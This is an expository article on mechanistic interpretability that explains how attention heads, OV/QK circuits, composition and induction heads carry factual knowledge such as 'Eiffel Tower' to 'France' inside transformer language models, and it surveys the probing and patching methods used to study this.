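# How attention moves factual knowledge between tokens in transformers

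## Facts, tokens and the parts of a transformer

A large language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Most are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. These models learn many facts from training on large amounts of text, and a plain prompt is often enough to elicit them. For example, after "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", a competent model gives "France" the highest probability. The prompt does not mention France, so the link between tower and country must be stored somewhere in the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. Factual recall is the process that gets this link from the parameters into the output.

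*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) uses this prompt and divides the fact the way most of the literature does. "The Eiffel Tower" is the subject, "is in the country of" is the relation, and "France" is the attribute, which the model has to supply. The paper also lists wrong answers that fit only the subject or only the relation. "Paris", "iron" and "Gustave" are related to the tower but are not countries, while "Pakistan", "China" and "Sudan" are countries unrelated to the tower. "France" fits both the subject and the relation, and an account of recall has to explain how the model gets to it.

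Part of the difficulty is that the model makes its prediction at the last token, "of", where the vector starts out representing only that word and contains no information about the Eiffel Tower. Whatever the model has stored about the tower must reach that position, and in a transformer only attention can carry information from one position to another.

### Tokens and their order

A transformer works on tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in the older models GPT-2 and GPT-J). Common words are usually one token, but names are often split into several. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the runner Pietro Mennea, whose name becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men", "nea". Answers can be split too, so the paper's experiments count "Wash" as a correct prediction of "Washington".

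The model keeps a vector for each token, a list of numbers whose length can range from a few hundred in a small model to tens of thousands in a large one. The computation at a token can use only that token and earlier ones. A mask enforces this by setting the attention score for every later token to minus infinity, which becomes a weight of zero.

The vectors at "The", "Eiffel" and "Tower" are therefore identical at every layer, whether the sentence continues with "is in the country of" or "was designed by". If the model looks up facts about the tower at those positions, it does so before the relation can have any influence, so it must either retrieve many facts at once or select the fact (and perhaps look it up) at a later token. The last subject token, "Tower", matters most because it is the first position where the whole name is available.

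This argument has two limits. First, when the relation tokens come after the subject, they can pick up information about it, so that information need not go straight from "Tower" to "of". Second, the argument depends on word order. In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the running example in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026), the relation comes before the subject, so the vectors at "Angela Merkel" can already depend on the relation.

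### What one layer does

A transformer passes its vectors through a stack of layers: 48 in the largest GPT-2, 28 in GPT-J. Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), and each part adds something to the vector at every token. For token $i$ and layer $\ell$,

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

The vector after the layer is the vector before it plus the attention output $a$ and the MLP output $m$. Geva and colleagues use this equation for GPT-2 and GPT-J, and Hochman and colleagues use it for the newer Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. In GPT-J, the MLP takes the same input as attention, without attention's output added, but the layer still adds both outputs to the vector.

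Because every step is an addition, one can unroll the equation all the way down. With $N$ for the last token and $L$ for the number of layers,

$$x_N^{L} = x_N^{0} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} a_N^{\ell} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} m_N^{\ell}$$

The final vector at "of" is the starting vector for "of" plus everything the layers added at that position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Layers interact only by reading from it and adding to it. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative, and the paper reports hints that some components do this.

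The attention output $a_i^{\ell}$ depends on the vectors at token $i$ and all earlier tokens. It is the sum of the outputs of attention heads, which run in parallel. Each head has a QK circuit, which determines how much weight each token gets, and an OV circuit, which determines what information the head copies and how it writes that information. The MLP output $m_i^{\ell}$ depends only on the vector at token $i$. Without attention between tokens, the model could therefore base its prediction at the last position only on the word "of" and what tends to follow it.

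What MLP layers contribute is harder to pin down. A common way to think of them is as key-value memories, an idea from a 2021 paper by Geva and co-authors. One can write the MLP output as a sum over neurons,

$$m = \sum_u g(x \cdot k_u)\, v_u$$

where $x$ is the incoming vector and $g$ a simple nonlinear function. Each neuron $u$ has a key $k_u$, which the layer compares with $x$, and a value $v_u$, which it adds in proportion to the match. A key that matches the vector for the Eiffel Tower could go with a value that points towards "France" or "Paris". As algebra this is exact. As a picture of where facts live it is something of a cartoon, since most neurons respond to several apparently unrelated inputs, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*.

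### From words to vectors and back

An embedding matrix, with one vector per vocabulary token, supplies the starting vectors $x_i^0$. At the other end an output matrix (many papers call it the unembedding) turns the last vector into scores. It also has one vector $u_w$ per vocabulary token $w$, and the score, or logit, is the dot product

$$z_w = x_N^{L} \cdot u_w$$

The softmax function then converts logits into probabilities:

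$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit for "France" is 2 higher than the logit for "Italy", "France" is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable, whether the logits are 12 and 10 or 2 and 0. Experimenters therefore often report the difference between the logits of the right answer and a plausible wrong one.

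The equations above leave out layer normalisation. Current models rescale the vector before each part of a layer and again before the output matrix. The classic version subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. Llama 2 and related models skip the subtraction and divide by the root mean square. Because the divisor depends on the whole vector, the contributions of different components are no longer strictly independent. If one head writes something very large, every other component's share shrinks. The usual workaround is to fix the divisor at its value for the given prompt, which restores linearity. Most work on recall does this or ignores the problem. Either approach seems reasonable, but the per-component numbers are then somewhat approximate.

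### Tools for looking inside

Much of the evidence about factual recall comes from three techniques. They measure different things, which helps explain a fair amount of the disagreement in this literature.

Vocabulary projection, or the logit lens, applies the final normalisation and the output matrix to a vector from the middle of the model, as if the remaining layers did not exist. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, compare it to the print statements programmers use to watch a value change. When Geva and colleagues projected GPT-2's vector for "Iron Man" at layer 40, the top words included "Marvel", "Ultron", "Avenger" and "Stark". The list also included "3" and "2", which look like guesses at the next word, since the films have sequels. A projection can therefore mix facts about the subject with next-word predictions.

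The projection works badly in early layers. The output matrix is suited to vectors in the format of the final layer, and earlier layers may use another one. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, show an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B in which the projection gives nothing interpretable before layer 21. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top word was often the input token. They also found a systematic bias towards certain words, about 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By comparison, the same measure gives 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a 160-million-parameter and a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. To address these problems, they developed the tuned lens, which adds a small trained correction for each layer (a matrix and an offset) so that the projection matches the final output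 as closely as possible.

Early readings are still hard to interpret, even though the correction helps. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to four models up to Llama3-8B. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens in the corpus made up over 75% of the top-ranked words, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Later layers changed almost 80% of those early choices. The researchers interpret the early words as statistical guesses by the model. The probe may also be the cause, since anything trained to imitate the final output will produce common words when the vector contains little other usable information, but they report checks against this. In either case, the absence of "France" from an early projection is weak evidence that the information is absent.

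*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, classes the method as correlational, because "France" may be readable in a vector that the model never uses for its answer. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that information later layers rely on may not appear among the top words at all.

Direct logit attribution applies the same matrix to the output of a single component. Since the final vector is a sum, the logit of "France" is also a sum, with one term for each head and each MLP layer:

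$$\mathrm{DLA}(c, w) = c_N \cdot u_w$$

Here $c_N$ is what component $c$ added at the last token. On prompts about athletes, for example, Chughtai and colleagues found a head in Pythia-2.8b that extracts "basketball" and no other sport.

Direct logit attribution measures only direct effects. A head may add nothing directly to the logit of "France" but still write information that a later MLP layer needs to raise that logit. The sum also includes only contributions at the last token, so it leaves out an MLP layer that loads facts about the tower at "Tower", even if that layer is essential. Researchers who rely mainly on this method will therefore tend to find the mechanisms of recall at the end of the prompt. The method is still sound as a measure of direct effects, but this limitation matters when two accounts disagree about where recall happens.

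Researchers use activation patching to test which parts of a model causally affect its output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the procedure with two prompts. Researchers first run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save an activation, such as the output of one MLP layer. They then run the model on "The Colosseum is in", replace that layer's output with the saved one, and measure how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". They repeat this for every layer of interest. Causal tracing is a variant that first corrupts the subject with noise. Attention knockout is a similar intervention that blocks one token from attending to another.

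The choice of prompts determines which components the experiment can find. Swapping the Louvre for the Colosseum locates components that handle the landmark, while swapping "in the city of" for "in the country of" locates those that select which attribute the model outputs. The experiment can't detect components that behave the same before and after a swap, including any that only mark the answer as a place.

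The direction of copying also matters. Copying vectors from the intact run into the altered one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer, while copying the other way tests whether they are necessary for it. The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads can perform the same function, removing one changes nothing, so both look unnecessary. Real models have such backup heads, which compensate when another head fails, though usually only partially. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a recovery of about 70% of the lost effect.

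Patching may also put a model in a state that no real prompt would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with a case where all natural vectors lie within a circle of radius $r$ around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives a vector at distance $r\sqrt{2}$, outside the circle. They found such departures in practice with three common intervention methods. Some are harmless because the difference does not affect later layers, but others can activate normally dormant pathways and so seem to confirm a mechanism that the model does not ordinarily use. Replacing a whole vector with one from another real prompt is probably safer than splicing coordinates, but later layers still process a Louvre vector in a sentence about the Colosseum.

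### Three accounts of recall

Three accounts from 2023 differ on how "France" gets to the last token, and they rest largely on older models such as GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia. Hochman and colleagues, working on newer models in 2026, still describe knowledge storage and retrieval as "far from being well understood". Geva and colleagues hold that early MLP layers fill the vector at "Tower" with many facts about the tower, and that the last token, once it has received the relation, queries that vector through attention heads that extract the matching attribute. Chughtai and colleagues hold that some components promote facts about the tower, others promote countries in general, and "France" is predicted because both raise its score, so no single step extracts the answer. Merullo and colleagues use prompts about capital cities to support an account in which the subject itself appears at the last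 token and a later MLP layer converts it into the answer, turning "Poland" into "Warsaw".

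## How one attention head moves information

In all three accounts, attention carries something from "Tower" to "of", but the accounts differ on what it carries. The algebra of a single head rules out some possibilities. Elhage and colleagues set out this algebra for very small models, with at most two attention layers and no MLP layers. Their description of a head also applies to larger models with few changes, but their descriptions of whole models do not.

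### Values, weights and output

A head computes its output at token $i$ in three steps. It multiplies the vector at each available token $j$ by a value matrix $W_V$, which gives a much shorter value vector:

$$v_j = W_V x_j$$

It then adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by an attention weight $A_{ij}$:

$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

The weights for a given token $i$ are never negative and sum to 1, so $r_i$ is a weighted average. An output matrix $W_O$ turns this average back into a vector of full length, which the head adds to the residual stream:

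$$h(x)_i = W_O r_i$$

In most of the models Elhage and colleagues studied, the residual stream has 768 dimensions and a value vector has 64. A head can therefore pass on at most 64 numbers about any source token (the token it attends to). If $W_V$ maps some part of the vector at "Tower" to zero, that part cannot reach "of" through this head.

Since each step is linear in the value vectors, the three collapse into one:

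$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

For all tokens at once, this becomes

$$h(x) = (A \otimes W_O W_V)\, x$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means that $A$ mixes information across tokens, while $W_O W_V$ acts on each token's vector separately. The two operations can happen in either order, so one can picture the head transforming the vector at "Tower" first and then delivering a fraction of the result to "of". The product $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ is the core of the OV circuit. Real models never compute this large matrix, because using the two thin ones separately gives the same result with much less computation.

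### How the head sets its weights

The attention weights come from two more matrices. $W_Q$ turns the vector at the attending token into a query, and $W_K$ turns the vector at each source token into a key. The dot product of query and key is the attention score, and a softmax over the scores gives the weights:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}(x^T W_Q^T W_K\, x)$$

Here $x$ has one column per token, and the softmax includes the mask that hides later tokens. Most models also divide the scores by a constant, which we can absorb into $W_Q$. The product $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$ is the core of the QK circuit. If a head can attend to only two tokens and one scores 1.39 higher than the other, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, since $e^{1.39}$ is about 4.

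In the Eiffel Tower prompt, the query comes from the vector at "of". If earlier layers have brought the relation to that position, the relation can affect the query and therefore the attention weight on "Tower". That weight is the only way the relation at "of" can affect what the head takes from "Tower", because the value vector at "Tower" and $W_O$ don't depend on the attending token.

The softmax also makes each source token's weight depend on the other tokens' scores, so a new token with a high score reduces the attention on "Tower" even if the score for "Tower" stays the same. When nothing matches, heads often attend to a default position, such as the first token of the text, where the value vector tends to be small. A large attention weight can therefore transfer almost no information, so Elhage and colleagues prefer to plot each weight multiplied by the length of the value vector.

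### Adding heads and freezing their patterns

Most code for transformers stacks the results of all the heads in a layer into one long vector and multiplies it by one large output matrix. This makes the heads look entangled, but cutting the matrix into one block per head shows that they are not:

$$\left[W_O^{1},\, W_O^{2},\, \dots\right] \begin{bmatrix} r^{1} \\ r^{2} \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = \sum_h W_O^{h}\, r^{h}$$

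The heads in a layer all read the same input, and each adds its own output independently. A head can use another head's output only if that other head is in an earlier layer, as the next section explains.

The softmax is the only nonlinear step in a head, apart from normalisation, which comes before it. Elhage and colleagues use this in a thought experiment that runs the model twice. The first run records every attention pattern. The second holds the patterns fixed at the recorded values, which makes each head a linear function of the vectors it reads.

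Freezing the patterns lets researchers divide a head's effect by source token as well as by head. With $N$ for the last token and $u_{\text{France}}$ for the output vector of "France", the amount that a head adds directly to the logit of "France" is

$$\sum_{j} A_{Nj}\; u_{\text{France}} \cdot W_{OV}\, x_j$$

Each term in the sum belongs to one token, such as "Tower" or "country". This extends direct logit attribution without extra computation, but it also doesn't measure indirect effects.

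An analysis with frozen attention patterns also doesn't explain why the head attended where it did. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, describes this as the main unsolved problem in understanding attention. It gives the example of a multiple-choice question, where the interesting part of the computation is choosing which answer to attend to. Similarly, in factual recall, an analysis with frozen patterns can trace how "France" reached the last token without explaining why the relation favoured the heads that promote it.

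### A model with one layer of attention

In a model with no layers at all, the logits are $W_U W_E\, t$, where $t$ marks the current token, $W_E$ is the embedding matrix and $W_U$ the output matrix. Such a model can only learn which tokens tend to follow which. With a single layer of attention heads and no MLP, the whole model is a product of three factors:

$$T = (\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U)\Big(\mathrm{Id} + \sum_h A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h\Big)(\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_E)$$

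Multiplying out the brackets turns the product into a sum:

$$T = \mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U W_E + \sum_h A^h \otimes (W_U W_{OV}^h W_E)$$

The $\mathrm{Id}$ in the first term means that no information moves between tokens. This direct path handles pairs such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". Every other term is a path through one head. The matrix $W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$ has a column for each possible source token, and the column for "Israel" lists how much the head would add to every token's logit if it gave "Israel" all its attention. A second matrix, $W_E^T W_{QK}^h W_E$, lists the attention score for every pair of tokens.

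With a vocabulary of 50,000, each of these matrices has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare this kind of understanding to having a large database and knowing how to query it. The algorithm is fully understood, but the contents are too large for anyone to hold in their head.

Scores for different attending tokens can't be compared because, as with logits, only differences between the scores for one attending token matter. A head may also have a zero entry because another head already does the same job. Position also affects attention, and a few heads respond mainly to it, for example by always attending to the current or previous token.

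### Skip-trigrams

Together, the two matrices describe three-token patterns, which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. In each pattern, the current token attends to an earlier source token, and the head changes the logit of a possible next token. One of their examples captures a small fact. When "Israel" appears earlier in the text and the current token is "K", a head raises the logit of "nes", which continues the name of Israel's parliament, the Knesset.

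The model has no MLP layers, so this association must be stored in its embedding, attention and output matrices. Attention heads can therefore store at least some facts, but this fact can be identified from only two tokens. In a one-layer model, the vector that a head reads at "Tower" contains nothing about "Eiffel", and the vector at "of" contains nothing about "country". "Eiffel" and "country" could each contribute separately to the logits, but the model cannot combine the tokens of the name into a single subject before the head reads them.

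Skip-trigrams also have a characteristic bug. If one head raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". With $a$ for the source token, $b$ for the attending token and $c$ for the next token, the head can only represent functions of the form

$$f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b)\, f_2(a,c)$$

The factor $f_1$ is the attention, and $f_2$ is the effect on the logits. For the head to favour "mind" over "bay" after "in", $f_2(\text{keep}, \text{mind})$ must be larger than $f_2(\text{keep}, \text{bay})$. The head then also favours "mind" after "at". Elhage and colleagues saw such errors often, and think they are probably a worthwhile tradeoff for the model overall.

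Factual recall has the same structure, with the Eiffel Tower in place of "keep", the relations "country of" and "city of" in place of "in" and "at", and "France" and "Paris" in place of "mind" and "bay". The same source has to give different outputs depending on which token attends to it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) calls sets of skip-trigrams like this "OV-incoherent" and notes that a single head cannot implement several of them without errors.

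The formula for $f$ is slightly too strict, because it leaves out the competition between source tokens. Suppose the next token is 1 after the sequences "ac:" and "bd:", and 0 after "ad:" and "bc:". Each letter alone leaves 1 and 0 equally likely, so no sum of skip-trigrams can predict the answer, but two heads in one layer can. The first head attends to "b" whenever it is present and writes nothing from it; otherwise it attends to the second letter and promotes 1 for "c" and 0 for "d". The second head does the same with "a", but with the outputs reversed. In each head, attention to one letter suppresses the output the head would have written from another. A one-layer model can therefore do somewhat more than a list of skip-trigrams suggests, and reading its matrices one entry at a time does not always reveal its behaviour.

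### Copying heads and other OV circuits

Most heads in the one-layer models copy tokens. When one of these heads attends to a token, it raises the logit of that token and, to a lesser extent, of similar ones. Some heads can copy a word even when it is split into different tokens the second time it appears. For example, the name "Ralph" is one token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" without one, and some heads at "R" attend back to the whole name and promote "alph".

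To detect copying automatically, Elhage and colleagues use the eigenvalues of $M = W_U W_{OV} W_E$. An eigenvector $v$ is a combination of tokens that the matrix only rescales:

$$M v = \lambda v$$

If an eigenvalue $\lambda$ is a positive real number, attending to the corresponding combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination. A random matrix should have about as many positive as negative eigenvalues. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) computes a single score, $\sum_i \lambda_i / \sum_i |\lambda_i|$, which is 1 when every eigenvalue is positive and real. By the eigenvalue test, 10 of the 12 heads in one of Elhage and colleagues' one-layer models copy significantly, which matches what they saw when they inspected the weights.

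The test has a real weakness, which they acknowledge. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens and the matrix

$$M = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & -3 \\ 2 & 4 \end{bmatrix}$$

The matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 2, which give it a perfect copying score. But its first column shows that attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1 and raises the other token's by 2. For the first token, the head stores an association instead of copying. This can happen when the eigenvectors are not at right angles. A high score is still good evidence of copying on average, since it is unlikely by chance, but it does not rule out other content in the same matrix.

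*ReDeEP* (2024), which presents a method for detecting hallucinations, uses the trace of $M$ instead, on the grounds that eigenvalues take a lot of computation in large models. The trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries, equals the sum of the eigenvalues, so one large eigenvalue can outweigh many small ones of the opposite sign. In the example above, the trace is 3, which is just as misleading. That much computation also seems avoidable, because the eigenvalues of $AB$ and $BA$ are the same apart from zeros. Elhage and colleagues use this to replace the 50,000-by-50,000 matrix with a 64-by-64 one.

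*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) gives the test some support. It reports that in small attention-only models, a copying score based on how heads behave when the model runs correlates well with the result calculated from their OV matrices. The calculation is more complicated in larger models because the first layer's MLP changes the token vectors before most heads read them, so researchers often apply that MLP to the embeddings first.

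*Copy Suppression* (2023) examines L10H7, a head in GPT-2 that lowers the logits of the tokens it attends to. In 78.24% of cases from ordinary web text where the head's attention was large, the attended token was among the ten that the head suppressed most. The head's weights therefore predicted its behaviour on real text fairly well.

Other heads map a token to a different one. Ferrando and colleagues describe successor heads, found in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2. When one of these heads attends to an item in a sequence, such as "Monday" or "one", it promotes the next item. If an OV circuit can turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", it could presumably also turn a country into its capital. A later section examines whether heads in large models store facts this way.

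### What the relation can and cannot change

A head's output at the last token is a sum over source tokens, and the last subject token $s$ contributes

$$A_{Ns}\, W_{OV}\, x_s$$

The relation at the last token affects only the weight $A_{Ns}$, a number between 0 and 1. For a given source vector, the relation can therefore change how strongly the head writes, but it cannot change or reverse the direction. This remains true with layer normalisation, because the rescaling of the source vector depends only on that vector.

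In an example with invented numbers, head A adds 3 to the logit of "France" and 1 to that of "Paris" when it attends fully to the subject, while head B adds 1 to "France" and 3 to "Paris". Any remaining attention goes to a token that contributes nothing. The two heads have separate QK circuits, so their attention weights can vary independently.

| Weight of head A | Weight of head B | "France" | "Paris" |
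|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

With weights of 0.8 on head A and 0.2 on head B, "France" gets $0.8 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 1 = 2.6$ and "Paris" gets $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 3 = 1.4$. Swapping the weights swaps the two totals. If the query from "country of" matches head A's keys better and the query from "city of" matches head B's better, the two heads together select the right answer, although each always writes the same mixture.

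Head A alone cannot do this, because it contributes three times as much to "France" as to "Paris" at any attention weight. Lowering the weight from 0.8 to 0.2 narrows the lead of "France" from 1.6 to 0.4, but "Paris" never overtakes it. A model with only this head would answer "France" to both questions unless something else distinguished them.

The selection of the right fact could also come from several other places. The same head might also attend to "country" and add something to its output that favours countries in general. The source vector could depend on the relation, if the relation comes first in the prompt or the head reads a token after "Tower". Or the head could deliver a mixed set of facts, and later layers could pick out the right one. The three accounts of recall differ on which of these happens, and the algebra alone does not favour any of them.

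### Heads that share a task

Small models can learn to solve a task with two attention heads that they cannot solve with one. Adhikari trained models with one layer of attention on sequences that contain one name twice and another once, where the task is to predict the name that appears once. A model with a single head gave each name a probability of about 0.5, while a model with two heads solved the task perfectly. Extra capacity does not explain the difference, because the heads in the second model were half as large and both models had the same number of parameters.

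The single head fails because an OV circuit that raises a name at one position also raises it at every other position, so a copying head cannot use a name's second appearance to lower it. In the two-head model, Adhikari found that the first head writes roughly the sum of the two names and the second writes roughly the correct name minus the incorrect one. If both outputs have size 1, the correct name gets $1 + 1 = 2$ and the incorrect one gets $1 - 1 = 0$. In the trained model, the second head also writes some of the sum. The training data included all 60 possible sequences, so the perfect score shows that two heads can represent the solution but does not test whether the model generalises.

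Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) describes two heads that work together in a model that has to learn OV-incoherent skip-trigrams. If a 0 appears anywhere earlier, the model should predict 4 after 1 and 5 after 2. One head attends to the current token and promotes the matching output, 4 or 5. The other attends to the 0 if there is one and writes nothing. If there is no 0, it attends to the current token instead and cancels what the first head wrote. The model therefore predicts 4 or 5 only when a 0 is present, even though neither head copies information from the 0.

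Someone who saw only the attention pattern would probably conclude that the second head fetches information from that token. Similarly, attention from "of" to "Tower" does not by itself show that facts about the tower move from "Tower" to "of". This version of the algorithm is idealised, and the trained models tended to divide the skip-trigrams between the two heads.

Anthropic's earlier update called such sharing attention head superposition, meaning that a model spreads more attention patterns across its heads than it has heads. In that update's toy models, once there were more incompatible skip-trigrams than heads, each skip-trigram involved at least two heads. After working out the two-head algorithm, the researchers were no longer sure that the label fit. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports a toy model that fits the label better, in which two heads do the work of five. The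 effect mostly disappeared when the original OV matrices were dense.

Preliminary evidence from real language models supports the same conclusion. Jermyn and colleagues used 100,000 learned features to approximate single attention layers of an 18-layer transformer. Each feature could move information using its own mixture of the heads' attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to one head, the approximation usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. They also found signs that some features span more than one layer.

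Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, reached a similar result by analyzing the weights. They split the weight matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces, so that as few as possible are needed to reproduce the model's output on any given input. In the attention layers, the pieces typically span several heads.

In a large model, "head A" and "head B" may therefore each correspond to a pattern shared among many heads. The limit on what one head can write from one source vector still holds for each of these heads, but not for their sum, because the relation can change each head's weight separately. So an experiment that examines or removes a single head may show only part of the computation that selects "France".

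## How attention heads work together across layers

Heads in the first layer read only the original token vectors. Heads in later layers read vectors that earlier heads have added to, so they can use the information those heads moved. Elhage and colleagues call this composition. The LessWrong post *Formalizing composition* points out that without it, a stack of attention layers would be equivalent to one layer with the same total number of heads.

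### Queries, keys and values

Suppose an earlier head adds a vector $o_i$ at each token $i$, so that a later head reads $x_i + o_i$. The later head's attention score for source token $j$ then has four parts:

$$(x_i + o_i)^T W_{QK}\,(x_j + o_j) = x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j + o_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j + x_i^T W_{QK}\, o_j + o_i^T W_{QK}\, o_j$$

$x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j$ is the score the later head would give if the earlier head had written nothing. The term $o_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j$ is Q-composition, where the earlier head's output is part of the query. The term $x_i^T W_{QK}\, o_j$ is K-composition, where that output is part of the key, and $o_i^T W_{QK}\, o_j$ combines the two. Both kinds of composition change where the later head attends.

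V-composition changes what the later head carries. From source token $j$, the head now writes

$$A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\,(x_j + o_j)$$

so it passes on some of what the earlier head brought to $j$, in addition to what was there from the start.

Two heads in different layers do not have to compose. Each reads and writes only a small part of the residual stream, so one head can easily write where another doesn't read. To measure how strongly two heads are connected, Elhage and colleagues compare the sizes of their weight matrices before and after multiplication. For K-composition between an earlier head $h_1$ and a later head $h_2$, the measure is

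$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\, W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F\; \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The ratio is 0 if the later head's keys ignore everything the earlier head writes, and it can't exceed 1. Random matrices also give a ratio above 0, so the researchers subtract the average for random matrices of the same shape. Most pairs of heads in their two-layer model came out below that average.

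The published diagram of these ratios was wrong. It showed substantial composition of only one kind, K-composition, and with only one head in the first layer. The researchers later found a bug in their own software, which had moved a matrix from one end of a product to the other to save computation. As in the copying test, this is safe for eigenvalues, but it can change the Frobenius norm. For example, let

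$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

Both $AB$ and $BA$ have only zero eigenvalues, but $AB$ has norm 1 and $BA$ has norm 0.

The faulty number happened to respond strongly to the pattern described in the next part and to filter out other composition. The corrected diagram still shows the K-composition with the same first-layer head, but it also shows two of the second-layer heads reading from another head, which attends to the last several tokens. The model therefore has more composition than the original text describes, though the main example still holds.

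### Induction heads

The first-layer head in that example attends mostly to the previous token. The second-layer heads that read from it are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

The opening of the first Harry Potter book, a standard test text in this work, mentions "the Dursleys" several times. The name splits into "D", "urs" and "leys". When "urs" comes up again, the model can predict "leys" in three steps:

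1. At the earlier "leys", the previous-token head has attended to "urs" and written a copy of it. The vector there now represents "leys" and also the fact that "urs" came before it.
2. At the new "urs", the induction head's query matches keys that contain "urs" as the previous token. The earlier "leys" has such a key, so it gets most of the attention.
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "leys".

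The circuit needs two layers because the keys are in effect shifted by one token. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that the earlier "leys" and the new "urs" initially share no information. A single head therefore has no basis for matching them.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* tests this explanation by building the shift into the architecture. Each head in the modified models mixes a token's key with the key before it, in a proportion learned during training:

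$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learned number, and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. Ordinary models with at least two layers go through a short period early in training when they become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. One-layer models normally never go through this period, but with the modified keys they did, and two-layer models went through it earlier.

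The weights of the original two-layer model also fit the explanation. The part of the attention score that comes from K-composition is

$$t_i^T \left( W_E^T\, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E \right) t_{j-1}$$

where $t_i$ marks the current token and $t_{j-1}$ the token before the source. For induction, the matrix in brackets should give high scores when the two tokens are the same, so most of its eigenvalues should be positive. The OV circuit should have positive eigenvalues too, because it copies. Elhage and colleagues found that all the induction heads scored near the maximum on both counts.

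They chose these heads for their large K-composition, so this could look circular. They reply that a large product of matrices need not have positive eigenvalues. The bug weakens the reply slightly because the faulty measure favoured induction in particular, but the measure was still a norm, so it gave no information about sign.

Induction can also work through Q-composition. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* reports evidence of this in GPT-2, which adds information about position to the residual stream. An earlier head at the new "urs" attends to the old "urs" and copies its position. The later head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) calls this earlier head a duplicate-token head. GPT-2 also seems to use K-composition. *Talking Heads* (2024) examines the connection from L4H11, a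 previous-token head, to the induction head L5H5.

### The test with random tokens

A head that attends to "leys" after "urs" might have learned only that the two often go together. To rule this out, Elhage and colleagues gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Nothing in the training data would help predict the next random token, but the induction heads still attended to the tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current one.

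*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* uses this test to define an induction head as one that, on a repeated random sequence, attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises that token's logit. Because the definition doesn't depend on mechanism, researchers can apply it to models whose weights they can't read directly. By this test, induction heads formed in every multi-layer model the paper studied, up to 13 billion parameters. For the larger models, the paper's evidence that these heads drive most in-context learning is correlational.

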